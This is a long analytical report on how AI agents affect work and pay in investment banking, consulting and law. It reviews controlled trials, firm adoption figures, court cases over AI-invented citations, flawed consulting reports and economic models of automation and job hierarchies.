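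In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) let some of their 164 law students use a language model in an exam. Only 26 per cent of those with access but no training used it, and access alone did not improve grades. About ten minutes of training raised use to 41 per cent and grades by 0.27 points, roughly a third of a letter grade, compared with untrained access. If the whole gain came from the extra 15 per cent who used the model, they would have gained 1.8 points each on average, nearly two letter grades. That is hard to believe, so the training probably helped existing users too, or the estimate is too high.

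The Minnesota students had to use AI for the first memo, so that trial measured the effect of using it. Chen and Bao measured the effect of offering it, which is closer to what happens when a firm buys licences and lets staff decide whether to use them.

### Boston Consulting Group in 2023

The best-known experiment with consultants is now dated as a test of AI, but it is still useful evidence of how professionals respond when a model is wrong. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran it with 758 people from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), first reported it in 2023 and published the final version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in 2026. Participants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4 through a chat window. They had good reason to try hard, because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus and the firm told supervisors about the top fifth of participants.

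About half the consultants worked on a new shoe, in 18 steps from listing ideas to writing a press release. A control group had no AI, a second group had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The control group averaged 4.4, the GPT-4 group 5.7 and the group with the introduction 5.9. Consultants with GPT-4 also reached the last question 23 to 28 per cent sooner. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, reports that the answers were more alike with AI, which could matter to clients who pay for original ideas.

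The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which brand had the most potential. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the conclusion. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants gave the right answer, compared with 70.6 per cent of those using GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who were also given the introduction. The introduction had improved the shoe work, but here it may have made people trust the model more. The gap between the two AI groups could also be due to chance.

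Participants finished the brand case about 7 minutes sooner with GPT-4 alone and 11 minutes sooner with GPT-4 and the introduction. Lijo's break-even defect cost, the time saved divided by the extra errors, is about 48 minutes in both groups. A wrong recommendation to a chief executive plainly does more harm than losing 48 minutes of work, so using GPT-4 was not worthwhile on this case.

Graders who didn't know the solution, some of them BCG consultants, gave higher marks for clarity and persuasiveness to recommendations written with AI, even among the incorrect ones. A manager reviewing such work would be less likely to notice a mistake, and in that situation an agent with a high pass rate can take more time than it saves.

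### Weaker and stronger performers

Several trials found that AI helped weaker performers most. Among BCG consultants with GPT-4, those in the lower half on a preliminary task improved by 31 per cent and those in the upper half by 11 per cent, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The 2023 draft gave 43 and 17 per cent, and people still quote those figures. In the GPT-4 trial by Choi and colleagues, the least skilled students gained most where quality rose at all. *AI and jobs* reports that Vincent AI sped up weaker students more than stronger ones.

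The BCG figures probably exaggerate the effect. They compare each group's score on the preliminary task with its later score using AI. Some consultants in the bottom half did badly on the first task through bad luck and would have done better on the next one anyway, while some in the top half had been lucky. After allowing for who had AI, a consultant who scored one point higher on the preliminary task scored only 0.17 points higher on the main one. Much of the gap would therefore have closed without GPT-4. Comparing the weaker half with similar consultants in the control group would be a fairer test.

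The same problem affects the Minnesota revision stage. Everyone used AI there, so no group shows how strong drafts would have fared without it, and grading the same memos a second time might also have pulled extreme scores towards the middle. But other results are harder to explain this way. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a separate study of law exams by Choi and Schwarcz, in which AI helped the weakest students a great deal while stronger students did worse. They also cite a contrary case, in which AI advice helped successful small-business owners in Kenya and harmed weaker ones. Skill may matter there because owners must judge which suggestions are sensible.

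None of these trials compared juniors with partners. The "weaker" performers were other law students or BCG consultants, whom a firm would still be glad to hire. The brand case provides some evidence that experience matters. Consultants with shorter tenure were about 12 percentage points less likely to solve it, across all three groups, but did as well as their colleagues on the shoe project. AI may narrow the differences in drafting among people of similar rank without giving an analyst a vice president's ability to notice what is missing.

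### Speed and quality across the trials

| Participants and task | AI tool | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 BCG consultants, shoe project | GPT-4 | 23–28% faster | Grades 30–34% higher |
| 373 BCG consultants, brand case | GPT-4 | 18–30% faster | 14–25 points fewer correct answers |
| 59 law students, legal tasks | GPT-4 | Much faster | Slight, uneven gains |
| 127 law students, six assignments | o1-preview or Vincent AI | 12–37% faster on five | 8–28% better on four |
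| Over 500 professionals, mostly online | 13 chat models | No clear saving | 0.6 points higher out of 7 |
| About 100 law students, first memo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Faster | 50–70% better |

A reasonable summary is that the tool saves about a quarter of the time on tasks that suit it. Saving a quarter of the time on all the core work in Vidgen and colleagues' survey would free a little under five hours of a 40-hour week. This estimate is optimistic, because the longest tasks in these trials took an hour or two, and nobody had to wait for a client or redo the analysis after a team meeting. The trials also can't show whether managers would fill the freed hours with more work. BCG consultants who finished the shoe project early had to stay until the time was up.

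In the legal trials, quality gains grew with each generation of models, while Merali found that people with better models produced no better work. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. The Minnesota students were summarising law they didn't know, so they had little reason to overrule a good draft. Merali's participants were working in their own field and may have preferred their own wording. If so, better models will raise quality most where people accept the draft, but errors are also most likely to get through there.

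All the models in the table are old. GPT-4 failed the brand case because it missed what the interview notes implied about the spreadsheet. The best agents now pass 95 per cent of APEX-Agents' consulting tasks, which often require combining files in this way, so they would probably solve the brand case. People's responses to plausible wrong answers may have changed much less than the models have.

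A consultant using a chat window reads each reply and decides what to ask next, which takes time but gives several chances to notice a mistake. But someone who delegates to one of today's agents sees only the finished model or memo. These trials therefore probably understate how much time agents can save, and may also understate how many errors reviewers would miss.

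## How agents are used inside banks, consultancies and law firms

Firms began using agents before trials had tested them. By late 2026, several large banks were using agents for regular work, McKinsey was tracking how much its staff used them, and nearly all law students in one survey of summer jobs were using AI of some kind. This experience is the main evidence on agents at work, but most published figures come from companies that sell the agents or firms that bought them.

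### Banks

Many of the agents that banks have described publicly are used outside investment banking. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes agents at UBS that gather information from meetings, accounts and emails and send financial advisers thousands of alerts a day, for example that a client's annuity is about to mature. The agents can also execute trades and transfer money, but only after an adviser approves them. BNY gives its "digital employees" logins, daily tasks and a human manager who checks their work. Morgan Stanley planned to start testing assistants in the summer of 2026 that would talk to clients at any hour. Its head of AI for wealth management said agents would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

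An adviser can check an alert about an annuity in seconds, but a merger model takes much longer to check, so agents' success with alerts is a poor guide to how well they would do in dealmaking.

Rogo, founded by former junior bankers, makes agents for deals. *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), describes how Rogo's agent Felix works inside a bank's own Excel models. Felix updates the figures, moves the forecast forward, refreshes the charts and adjusts the list of comparable companies. If the forecast cash flow for 2027 turns negative, it can trace the formulas back to the assumptions that changed and suggest a correction. In very complex models, it also checks some of the calculations by redoing them in Python.

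Rogo's agents can also pass work to one another. On the sale of a company, one agent drafts the teaser and the longer memorandum for potential buyers, another values the company, and an agent then screens for buyers. These tasks are a good part of an analyst's job on a sale. Rogo's counts of users and runs don't measure how much bankers had to correct. In the April test by Lau and colleagues, bankers found none of the tested agents' work ready to send.

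Citi started using Rogo in November 2026, and Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are also clients (Davies, *Morning Coffee*). AI developers now compete with Rogo. Anthropic released agents for pitchbooks and credit memos in May. In September, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, which connects GPT-6 Astra to data from companies such as PitchBook (Lucy, 2026, *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*).

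Davies expects junior bankers to become reviewers who type "pls fix" into a chat window instead of receiving the message in the middle of the night. Rogo's chief executive, Gabe Stengel, described a bigger change in an interview covered in 华尔街见闻's *华尔街最火的“金融AI”创始人*. A managing director who had not touched Excel in 25 years now uses Rogo's software himself. He used to spend three days going back and forth with analysts over a five-page client document. Working alone saves time, but it also removes the analyst, associate and vice president who would have checked the numbers, and he may not be able to check them as well after 25 years away from spreadsheets.

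### Consultancies

McKinsey launched Lilli, its internal AI tool, in July 2023. McKinsey staff report that it saves them time finding and summarising the firm's knowledge, according to Hunt Scanlon's *McKinsey Continues to Deliver Value; It Just Charges Differently for it Now* (2025). When they use it this way, consultants still decide what the material means for the client.

The firm now also tracks its employees' use of agents. According to Sina's *麦肯锡为员工推出“2026年度AI报告”，为3.5万名员工总结AI使用情况* (2026), in December 2026 McKinsey sent 35,000 employees a personal report on their year with AI. It sorted people into four levels, from beginner to advanced, and showed their favourite tools, their use of agents and how many tokens they had used. (Tokens are the pieces of text that AI companies count when they charge for a model.) It also matched each person with one of eight figures from the firm's history,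 including Barbara Minto, who is known for her work on presentations. McKinsey says the report is meant to help employees find new tools and learn to use AI responsibly. Logs like these can show who uses agents most, but not whether a project finished sooner or the client got better advice.

### Law firms

Harvey's agents draft documents for a partner to review, much as they do in Harvey's benchmark. CoCounsel, an assistant from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, helps lawyers with research. Many lawyers also use ordinary chatbots. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work.

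Under federal rules, the lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it, whichever tool wrote the draft. Hicks, who writes for the non-profit Free Law Project, sets out what that lawyer has to check. Software can find citations to cases that don't exist, and another kind of software, a citator, flags rulings that a later court has overturned. Somebody has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument, and only a lawyer who knows the client can spot a weak argument.

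In Harvey's tests of AI-written briefs, which Hicks cites, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Corporate lawyers face the same problem when an agent marks up a contract, because a concession that is harmless for one client may hurt another.

### How much the adoption figures are worth

| Finding | What it counts | Kind of evidence |
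|---|---|---|
| 51% of banks, June 2026 | Banks piloting agents | Survey by KPMG, which advises banks on agents |
| 40,000 people at over 300 institutions, August 2026 | Users of Rogo | Vendor's figure |
| 95% engagement across about 600 seats at Baird, a US investment bank | Use of Rogo | Vendor's figure |
| 72% of McKinsey staff, December 2025 | Active users of Lilli | McKinsey's own count |
| Up to 30% less time | Finding and summarising knowledge with Lilli | Estimates by McKinsey staff |
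| 96% of summer associates, 2026 (80% in 2025) | Any use of AI at work | Survey by Law360 Pulse |

McKinsey's figure is the only one about time, and it is the weakest because employees estimated their own savings, "up to" gives the top of the range, and the estimate covers one activity. The survey of summer associates is better evidence that young lawyers use AI, but someone who asked a chatbot one question in July counts the same as someone who drafted every memo with it.

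Usage logs give a rough idea of how often people use these tools. Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month. If 72 per cent of 35,000 employees were active, each sent about 20 prompts a month, or about one per working day. That figure is a year old, and usage has probably risen since. At Baird, Rogo counts about 10,000 automated tasks a week, or 17 per seat, which is about three per working day. Bankers there seem to use the software routinely.

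It is unclear what Rogo means by a "task". It counts more than 250,000 tasks at Baird and 430,000 runs of its shared agents across all its clients. Baird is one of more than 300 clients, so it is unlikely to account for over half of all the work. A task is therefore probably much smaller than an agent run, perhaps a single request.

### What slows use

Bankers handle information that would move a company's share price if it became public. According to Stengel, banks need a record of every action an agent takes, detailed enough to reconstruct it for a regulator. Rogo also separates data and limits who can see it, and spent about two years on such work before selling its product widely. Stengel has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, since he argues that it will keep OpenAI and Anthropic from replacing Rogo. Banks including Citi and Barclays have also invested in Rogo, so their use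 of it is not a wholly independent endorsement.

Agents also need access to files. Rogo connects its agents to databases such as Capital IQ through a bank's existing licences. Each bank has its own templates and definitions, so Rogo sends former bankers and engineers to adapt the agents on site. In one week of July 2026, they and their clients built more than 2,450 custom agents. Adapting agents is slow and expensive, and a firm that bought only a general model would have to do much of this work itself. Almazora notes that banks are giving agents access to internal systems while still working out how to supervise them.

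Lawyers must also protect privilege, the rule that lets a client withhold confidential legal advice from an opponent in court. A federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). A chief executive who asks a public chatbot whether a merger might break competition law could later have to hand over the conversation. The ruling doesn't necessarily extend to a tool that a law firm runs for its own lawyers, but it gives firms a reason to be strict about which tools people use.

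The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 requires managers at law firms to set clear policies on AI. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, explains that the amount of checking required under the opinion depends on the tool and the task. A firm therefore can't comply by checking a fixed percentage of citations. Partners have to decide how much checking is enough, and they are responsible if they are wrong.

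Clients put little pressure on law firms to adopt AI faster. More than 80 per cent of senior corporate counsel do not require their law firms to use AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *The $2,000 hour problem*. Thomson Reuters sells AI to law firms and would presumably prefer a lower figure, which makes this one more credible.

### Invented citations in court

Court decisions are the best public record of AI errors in professional work, because judges describe what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions about material that AI made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It listed 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

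Most of these cases involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill AI analysed the database in October and counted 587 US entries that involved lawyers, including 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026. Only 117 of these entries name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT, and 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel.

The penalties vary widely:

- Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases. In the 158 cases with a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.
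- A federal judge in New York ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
- Another judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
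- A federal appeals court fined the lawyers in one immigration case $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

Judges in several cases wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly.

The case closest to corporate practice is *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and did not verify its citations. When the other side pointed out that some quotations were false, he removed the quotation marks but left the wrong descriptions of the cases in place. He led his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had a written AI policy and had trained over 200 people. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the court did not sanction the firm, so the policy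 seems to have protected the firm better than the client.

Courts also look at who did the work. In another Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but sanctioned only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

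Large commercial disputes are affected too. In a $21 million High Court case in London between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). A tracker kept by a barrister had reached 100 UK cases by October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). The tracker also includes suspected cases, so the two figures don't conflict.

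### Faulty consulting reports

Errors in consulting usually come to light only when a report is public, so the known cases involve governments or the firms' own publications.

In September 2026, the mayor of Wellington said that AI had written large parts of a Deloitte report on the city council's staffing, which cost $435,000 (presumably in New Zealand dollars). *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026) reports that the document counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by $21.5 million. Its small print said that the assumptions needed validating and that nobody should rely on the report for decisions. Deloitte had not offered a refund, although a similar dispute in Australia had ended with a partial one. A year earlier, a Deloitte report on health care for a Canadian province had cited nonexistent studies and attributed them to real researchers, according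 to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025).

KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after organisations including UBS and Britain's National Health Service said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). KPMG's survey of banks' pilots is a separate publication from the same month. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes invented citations and footnotes in several PwC reports.

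No individual consultant seems to have been penalized in any of these cases. A lawyer can lose the right to appear in court over a filing they signed, but a consulting report goes out under the firm's name, and the usual consequences are embarrassment and sometimes a refund. A partner at a consultancy therefore has less personal reason than a litigator to check every footnote, although losing a large client would hurt.

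### Why the number of known errors gives no error rate

The database includes only faulty documents that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. It cannot be used to calculate an error rate, which would require counts of all faulty documents and all documents produced with AI. Charlotin states that the database does not track all fake citations or all AI use in court filings.

The 361 cases from 2026 are not enough to calculate an error rate for documents US lawyers write with AI, because the rate also depends on how many they filed and what share of the faulty ones courts caught. If lawyers filed 500,000 in that period and courts caught one faulty document in ten, 3,610 would have been faulty, or 0.7 per cent. If they filed five million and courts caught half of the faulty ones, the rate would be 0.014 per cent, a fiftieth of the first estimate.

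UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study published in 2025 in which legal research tools produced false content 17 to 33 per cent of the time. That rate is for older tools answering questions the researchers chose, before any lawyer checked the answers.

The trend in the database is also hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and thinks there are not that many cases. He is probably right that wholly invented cases have become rarer. But the database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and late November, more than the 117 cases he had found for the fourth quarter, so he must have added some older cases too. The figures for recent quarters will therefore keep rising. Lawyers may also be making more of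 the subtler errors Hicks describes, where the case is real and a citation check finds nothing wrong.

There is almost no public record of errors in deal work. Judges do not normally review merger models, and a buyer that discovers a missed contract clause after closing is more likely to negotiate privately with its law firm than to announce the mistake.

### Why wide use can go with small gains

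*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of companies across many industries. Forty per cent of respondents at large organisations said they were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. According to ZDNet Korea's *"AI로 일 빨라졌다" 80%…"AI가 이익에 기여" 37%뿐* (2026), about 80 per cent of AI users said it made them more productive, but only 37 per cent of respondents said it had contributed to their company's profit. That share had not changed in a year.

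Part of the explanation is that even a large saving on one task can free only a small share of a firm's hours. Suppose consultants spend a fifth of their week finding and summarising information. If 72 per cent of staff used Lilli and each saved the full 30 per cent of that time, the firm would free 0.72 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 4.3 per cent of its hours, or about 1.7 hours per person in a 40-hour week. Checking the answers would use up some of that. A gain of this size is hard to see in a firm's accounts, particularly at an advisory bank such as Moelis, where a change in the average fee can move revenue by far more.

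Costs also rise with use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'You just hired a million bad employees'*, quotes one executive's private estimate that spending on tokens had grown from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, reports that companies' AI bills keep growing even though the price per token has been falling. Counting tokens also rewards inefficient use, because an employee who runs an agent five times to get one usable slide looks like a more advanced user than a colleague who gets it right the first time.

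Firms may also spend the time they save on work that doesn't bring in revenue. Davies doubts that junior bankers will enjoy producing a dozen pitches that nobody reads. Agents would help those analysts produce more documents, but the bank would earn nothing from them.

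## Economic models of cheaper expert work

Most banks, consultancies and law firms have used agents for only a year or two, which is too short for hiring, pay and fees to settle. Economists use models to work out where they might settle, starting from a few assumptions about people, machines and clients. Four of these models are relevant to these professions, and they differ on who gains most from cheaper expert work.

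### Tasks, new work and demand

The usual starting point is the task model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in 2019. They treat a job as a set of tasks and ask which ones people do and which ones machines do. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes three effects of automating some of the tasks:

- Displacement: machines take over work that people used to do, so employers need fewer hours of labour for each project.
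- Productivity: projects cost less to produce, so clients may buy more of them, including the parts that people still do.
- New tasks: automation creates work that people do better than machines, such as checking an agent's contract summaries.

Theory alone cannot show which effect is largest. Suppose a consulting project takes 100 hours, agents take over 40 of them, and the firm cuts its fee by 20 per cent, passing on part of the saving. The firm must then sell 67 per cent more projects (100 / 60 = 1.67) to keep its consultants as busy as before.

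The price elasticity is ln(1.67) / ln(1.25), or about 2.3, if every one per cent price cut raises sales by the same percentage and the small cuts compound. Economists often make this assumption because the simpler ratio, 67 divided by 20, or about 3.3, changes with the size of the price cut. The logarithmic method gives exactly 1 when hours and price fall by the same proportion.

The table shows how total hours change when each project takes 40 per cent fewer hours.

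| Price elasticity | Fee falls 10% | Fee falls 20% | Fee falls 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −37% | −33% | −23% |
| 1.0 | −33% | −25% | 0% |
| 1.5 | −30% | −16% | +29% |
| 2.3 | −24% | 0% | +94% |

The effect on hours worked depends as much on the size of the fee cut as on how clients respond to it. If the firm keeps its whole fee, hours fall however elastic demand is, because clients have no price cut to respond to.

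In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas argues that whether automation leads to hiring or layoffs depends on demand and the number of tasks in the job. By this reasoning, employment of consultants may grow if better work and lower prices bring in enough clients. Imas gives no estimate of the elasticity of demand for consulting, so whether it is nearer to 0.5 or 2.3 remains a guess.

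The price elasticity of demand probably differs between services. A buyer who pays a bank 1 per cent of a $1 billion purchase would save $2 million if the bank cut its fee by a fifth. A saving of 0.2 per cent of the price would rarely turn a bad deal into a good one, so cheaper advice should create few extra deals. Demand for due diligence looks more responsive to price, since clients could have every contract read instead of a sample. A single firm that cuts its fee also wins work from rivals, so its own elasticity is higher than the profession's, but only the profession's elasticity matters for the total number of jobs.

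New tasks can offset some of the lost hours. If people spend 10 hours per project checking the agents' work, hours per project fall by only 30 per cent, and the demand elasticity needed to keep total hours constant drops from 2.3 to 1.6. But managers would probably do much of that checking, which wouldn't help the analysts whose work has gone.

High pay gives firms another reason to automate. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which some jobs pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, and firms automate those jobs first. For example, an associate might cost a firm $222 an hour but be able to earn only $120 in another job. If an agent and its reviewer cost $150 for the same work, the firm saves $72 an hour and the associate loses $102. The economy loses $30 an hour, because it spends $150 to free time worth $120.

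This would make bank analysts and law associates obvious targets. But some of their pay compensates them for working nights and weekends, and that part isn't a premium that a firm can save by automating.

### When one weak step spoils the work

The task model adds up effects on separate tasks, so it assumes that automating a spreadsheet doesn't affect the quality of the advice. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. It builds on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. Harvey's all-or-nothing pass rule works in much the same way.

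When an agent takes over one part of a job, the worker has more time to do the other parts well, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. If a consultant gets each of a report's four parts right 90 per cent of the time, the whole report is right 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If an agent then does one part just as accurately, and the extra time lets the consultant get each of the other three right 95 per cent of the time, the whole report is right 77 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.95³). The report would be as good as before even if the agent got its part right only 77 per cent of the time.

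Imas models the general case, in which a person divides the day equally among n tasks and does each with quality q, so output is qⁿ. If agents take over k tasks with quality θ, the person has more time for each remaining task, and output becomes θᵏ × (q × n/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. When an agent takes over one of four tasks, output rises if the agent's quality is above 42 per cent of the person's original quality.

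That figure is too generous for these professions. It assumes that spending twice as long on a task doubles the quality of the work, but a price-earnings ratio is no more correct after two hours than after one. The assumption is more reasonable for preparing for a negotiation or working out what a client really wants.

The focus effect also has a limit. In this example, agents do three of the four tasks and one person spends the whole day on the fourth. The quality that person reaches is defined as 100 per cent. Ignoring the agents' running costs, the formula gives the following output, as a percentage of the output when all four tasks are done at that quality.

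| Agents' quality on each task | Agents alone | Agents and one person | Added by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 75% | 31.6 | 42.2 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 65.6 | 72.9 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The person becomes more valuable as the agents improve, up to 75 per cent. After that the person's contribution shrinks, and it disappears when the agents do the last task just as well. Pay may start to fall before that point. Gans notes that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the firm can then threaten to do without the worker.

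Models of whole economies show the same pattern. In Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021), automating some steps of a task raises demand for people to do the rest, but automating every step lowers demand for labor. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), total wages rise with automation at first and then fall, even though output keeps growing.

Gans and Goldfarb also expect firms to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the return on automating the next. In a similar model by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, AI takes over chains of neighbouring steps within a job. They find that people use AI less in jobs where the steps that suit it are scattered, which fits the model. A company profile for a pitch suits this kind of automation because an agent can find the filings, extract the figures, calculate the ratios and draw the charts without a break.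 A contract negotiation is poorly suited to it, since the lawyer has to go back to the client between steps.

Imas uses the management consultant as an example of a worker who should do well. The consultant's job combines research, data analysis, presentation design, client communication, strategic reasoning, team coordination and relationship management, and agents can take over only some of these. But in a real team, the business analyst does most of the research, data analysis and presentation design. If agents take over those tasks, the extra focus goes to the engagement manager and the partner.

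*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which firms can redraw jobs after automation. A firm can keep the top job and eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated work. Gans and Goldfarb are probably right that exposure scores overstate job losses where tasks depend on each other, but I see little reason to expect this interdependence to protect first-year analysts, whose work consists of a few tasks that agents already do well.

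### Juniors, seniors and the problems they pass up

A 2000 model by the economist Luis Garicano explains why firms divide work between ranks. Juniors handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to seniors, who therefore spend their time only on exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this hierarchy.

In their model, a person with knowledge z can solve a share z of all problems, and each project brings one problem. A junior who is stuck asks a senior. Answering takes a fraction h of the time needed for a project, whether or not the senior knows the solution. One senior can therefore support n = 1 / (h × (1 − z)) juniors with knowledge z.

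If h is one half and juniors can solve half of all problems, one senior can support four juniors. If the senior can solve 90 per cent, the five finish 3.6 projects together, compared with 2.9 if each worked alone. Juniors who know more ask fewer questions, so one senior could support eight juniors who can each solve three quarters of the problems. In this model, leverage spreads scarce knowledge over more projects.

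Ide and Talamàs assume that all agents have the same knowledge and that computing power is plentiful, so people's time limits output. An autonomous agent can do a junior's job, advise juniors or complete projects by itself. Ide and Talamàs also consider agents that can only give advice. The results below come from solving the model with h at one half and knowledge spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in their charts. The junior-level agent solves 50 per cent of problems and the senior-level agent 85 per cent. Earnings are measured in finished projects.

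| Person | Before AI | Junior-level agents, working alone | Senior-level agents, working alone | Junior-level agents, advice only | Senior-level agents, advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves nothing alone | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Solves 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Solves 90% | 1.14 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Solves everything | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.24 |

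Junior-level agents that work alone cut a typical junior's pay by 20 per cent, because the junior competes with agents that cost 0.50. A senior who solves 90 per cent of problems earns 40 per cent more by supervising cheap agents instead of people. Some of the more able juniors become supervisors, because there is more routine work to supervise.

Senior-level agents reverse much of this. Juniors get cheap expert advice and earn slightly more, while less able seniors are worse off and some go back to routine work. Only the very best seniors still gain, because they can solve problems the agents can't.

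If agents can only advise, juniors gain the most, because agents don't compete with them for routine work. Seniors lose part of their advisory business and get no cheap labour in return. Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is lower than when agents can work alone, because some computing power goes unused.

This may explain why trials with chat assistants, which give advice, so often found that weaker performers gained most. Ide and Talamàs warn that the finding may not extend to AI that does the work independently. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) reach a related conclusion from a different model, in which inequality between workers often falls and then rises as the technology improves.

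Ide and Talamàs cite two pieces of evidence from these professions. In a 2022 survey by the legal software company Litera, merger lawyers reported that automated document review had let juniors spend more time on clients and legal analysis. A 2024 study by Beane and Anthony found that junior analysts in investment banks were becoming more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that once involved them. Both fit the case of junior-level agents. However, Ide and Talamàs call the evidence anecdotal, and it predates today's agents.

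The model also leaves out the main difficulty with those agents, which is that they often hand in a wrong answer that looks finished. It assumes that an agent passes to the senior exactly the problems it can't solve. If a senior had to check everything, and each check took as long as answering a question, one senior could supervise two junior-level agents, not four. The senior who solves 90 per cent of problems would then earn 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8, less than the 0.9 from working alone. The 40 per cent rise depends on keeping the average time for checking and fixing to a quarter of the time a project takes.

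The other weakness of Ide and Talamàs's model is its assumption that there is always more work than people and agents can do, which rules out unemployment. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the agents loses their job. Banks most likely fall between these two cases, because they can always make more pitches even though the number of companies for sale is limited.

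Real agents are also better than people at some things and worse at others, so nobody can rank them on one scale with juniors and seniors. *The Turing Valley* (2024), a model by the same two economists, allows for this and finds that people and AI can then solve problems together that neither could solve alone. For example, a banker might know that a client will never sell to a certain rival, while the agent has read every filing.

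Knowledge is fixed in Ide and Talamàs's model, so a junior who does less routine work doesn't end up knowing less. In the model in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), people learn on the job, and cheaper technology can push an economy into a state where too few people learn this way.

### Automating the easy part or the expert part

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect of automation depends on which part of a job it removes. Their two main assumptions are that experts can do easier tasks but less expert workers can't do harder ones, and that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't do.

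If machines take over an occupation's easy tasks, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls relative to other occupations. If machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment rises and pay falls. Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two groups of American clerks whose routine work computers took over.

| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
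|---|---|---|
| What computers mostly took over | The easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | The harder tasks, such as checking stock against prices |
| Employment, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

They found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by how rare and field-specific the words in official task descriptions were, so "elasticity" counts as more expert than "profit". This measure is crude and can miss expert work described in ordinary words, including a good deal of management consulting.

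Autor and Thompson acknowledge that bookkeeping jobs may have fallen for another reason. Businesses may already have had as much bookkeeping as they wanted, so they needed fewer clerks when each clerk worked faster. The model excludes this possibility by assuming a demand elasticity above 1 for every occupation, which looks doubtful for deal advice.

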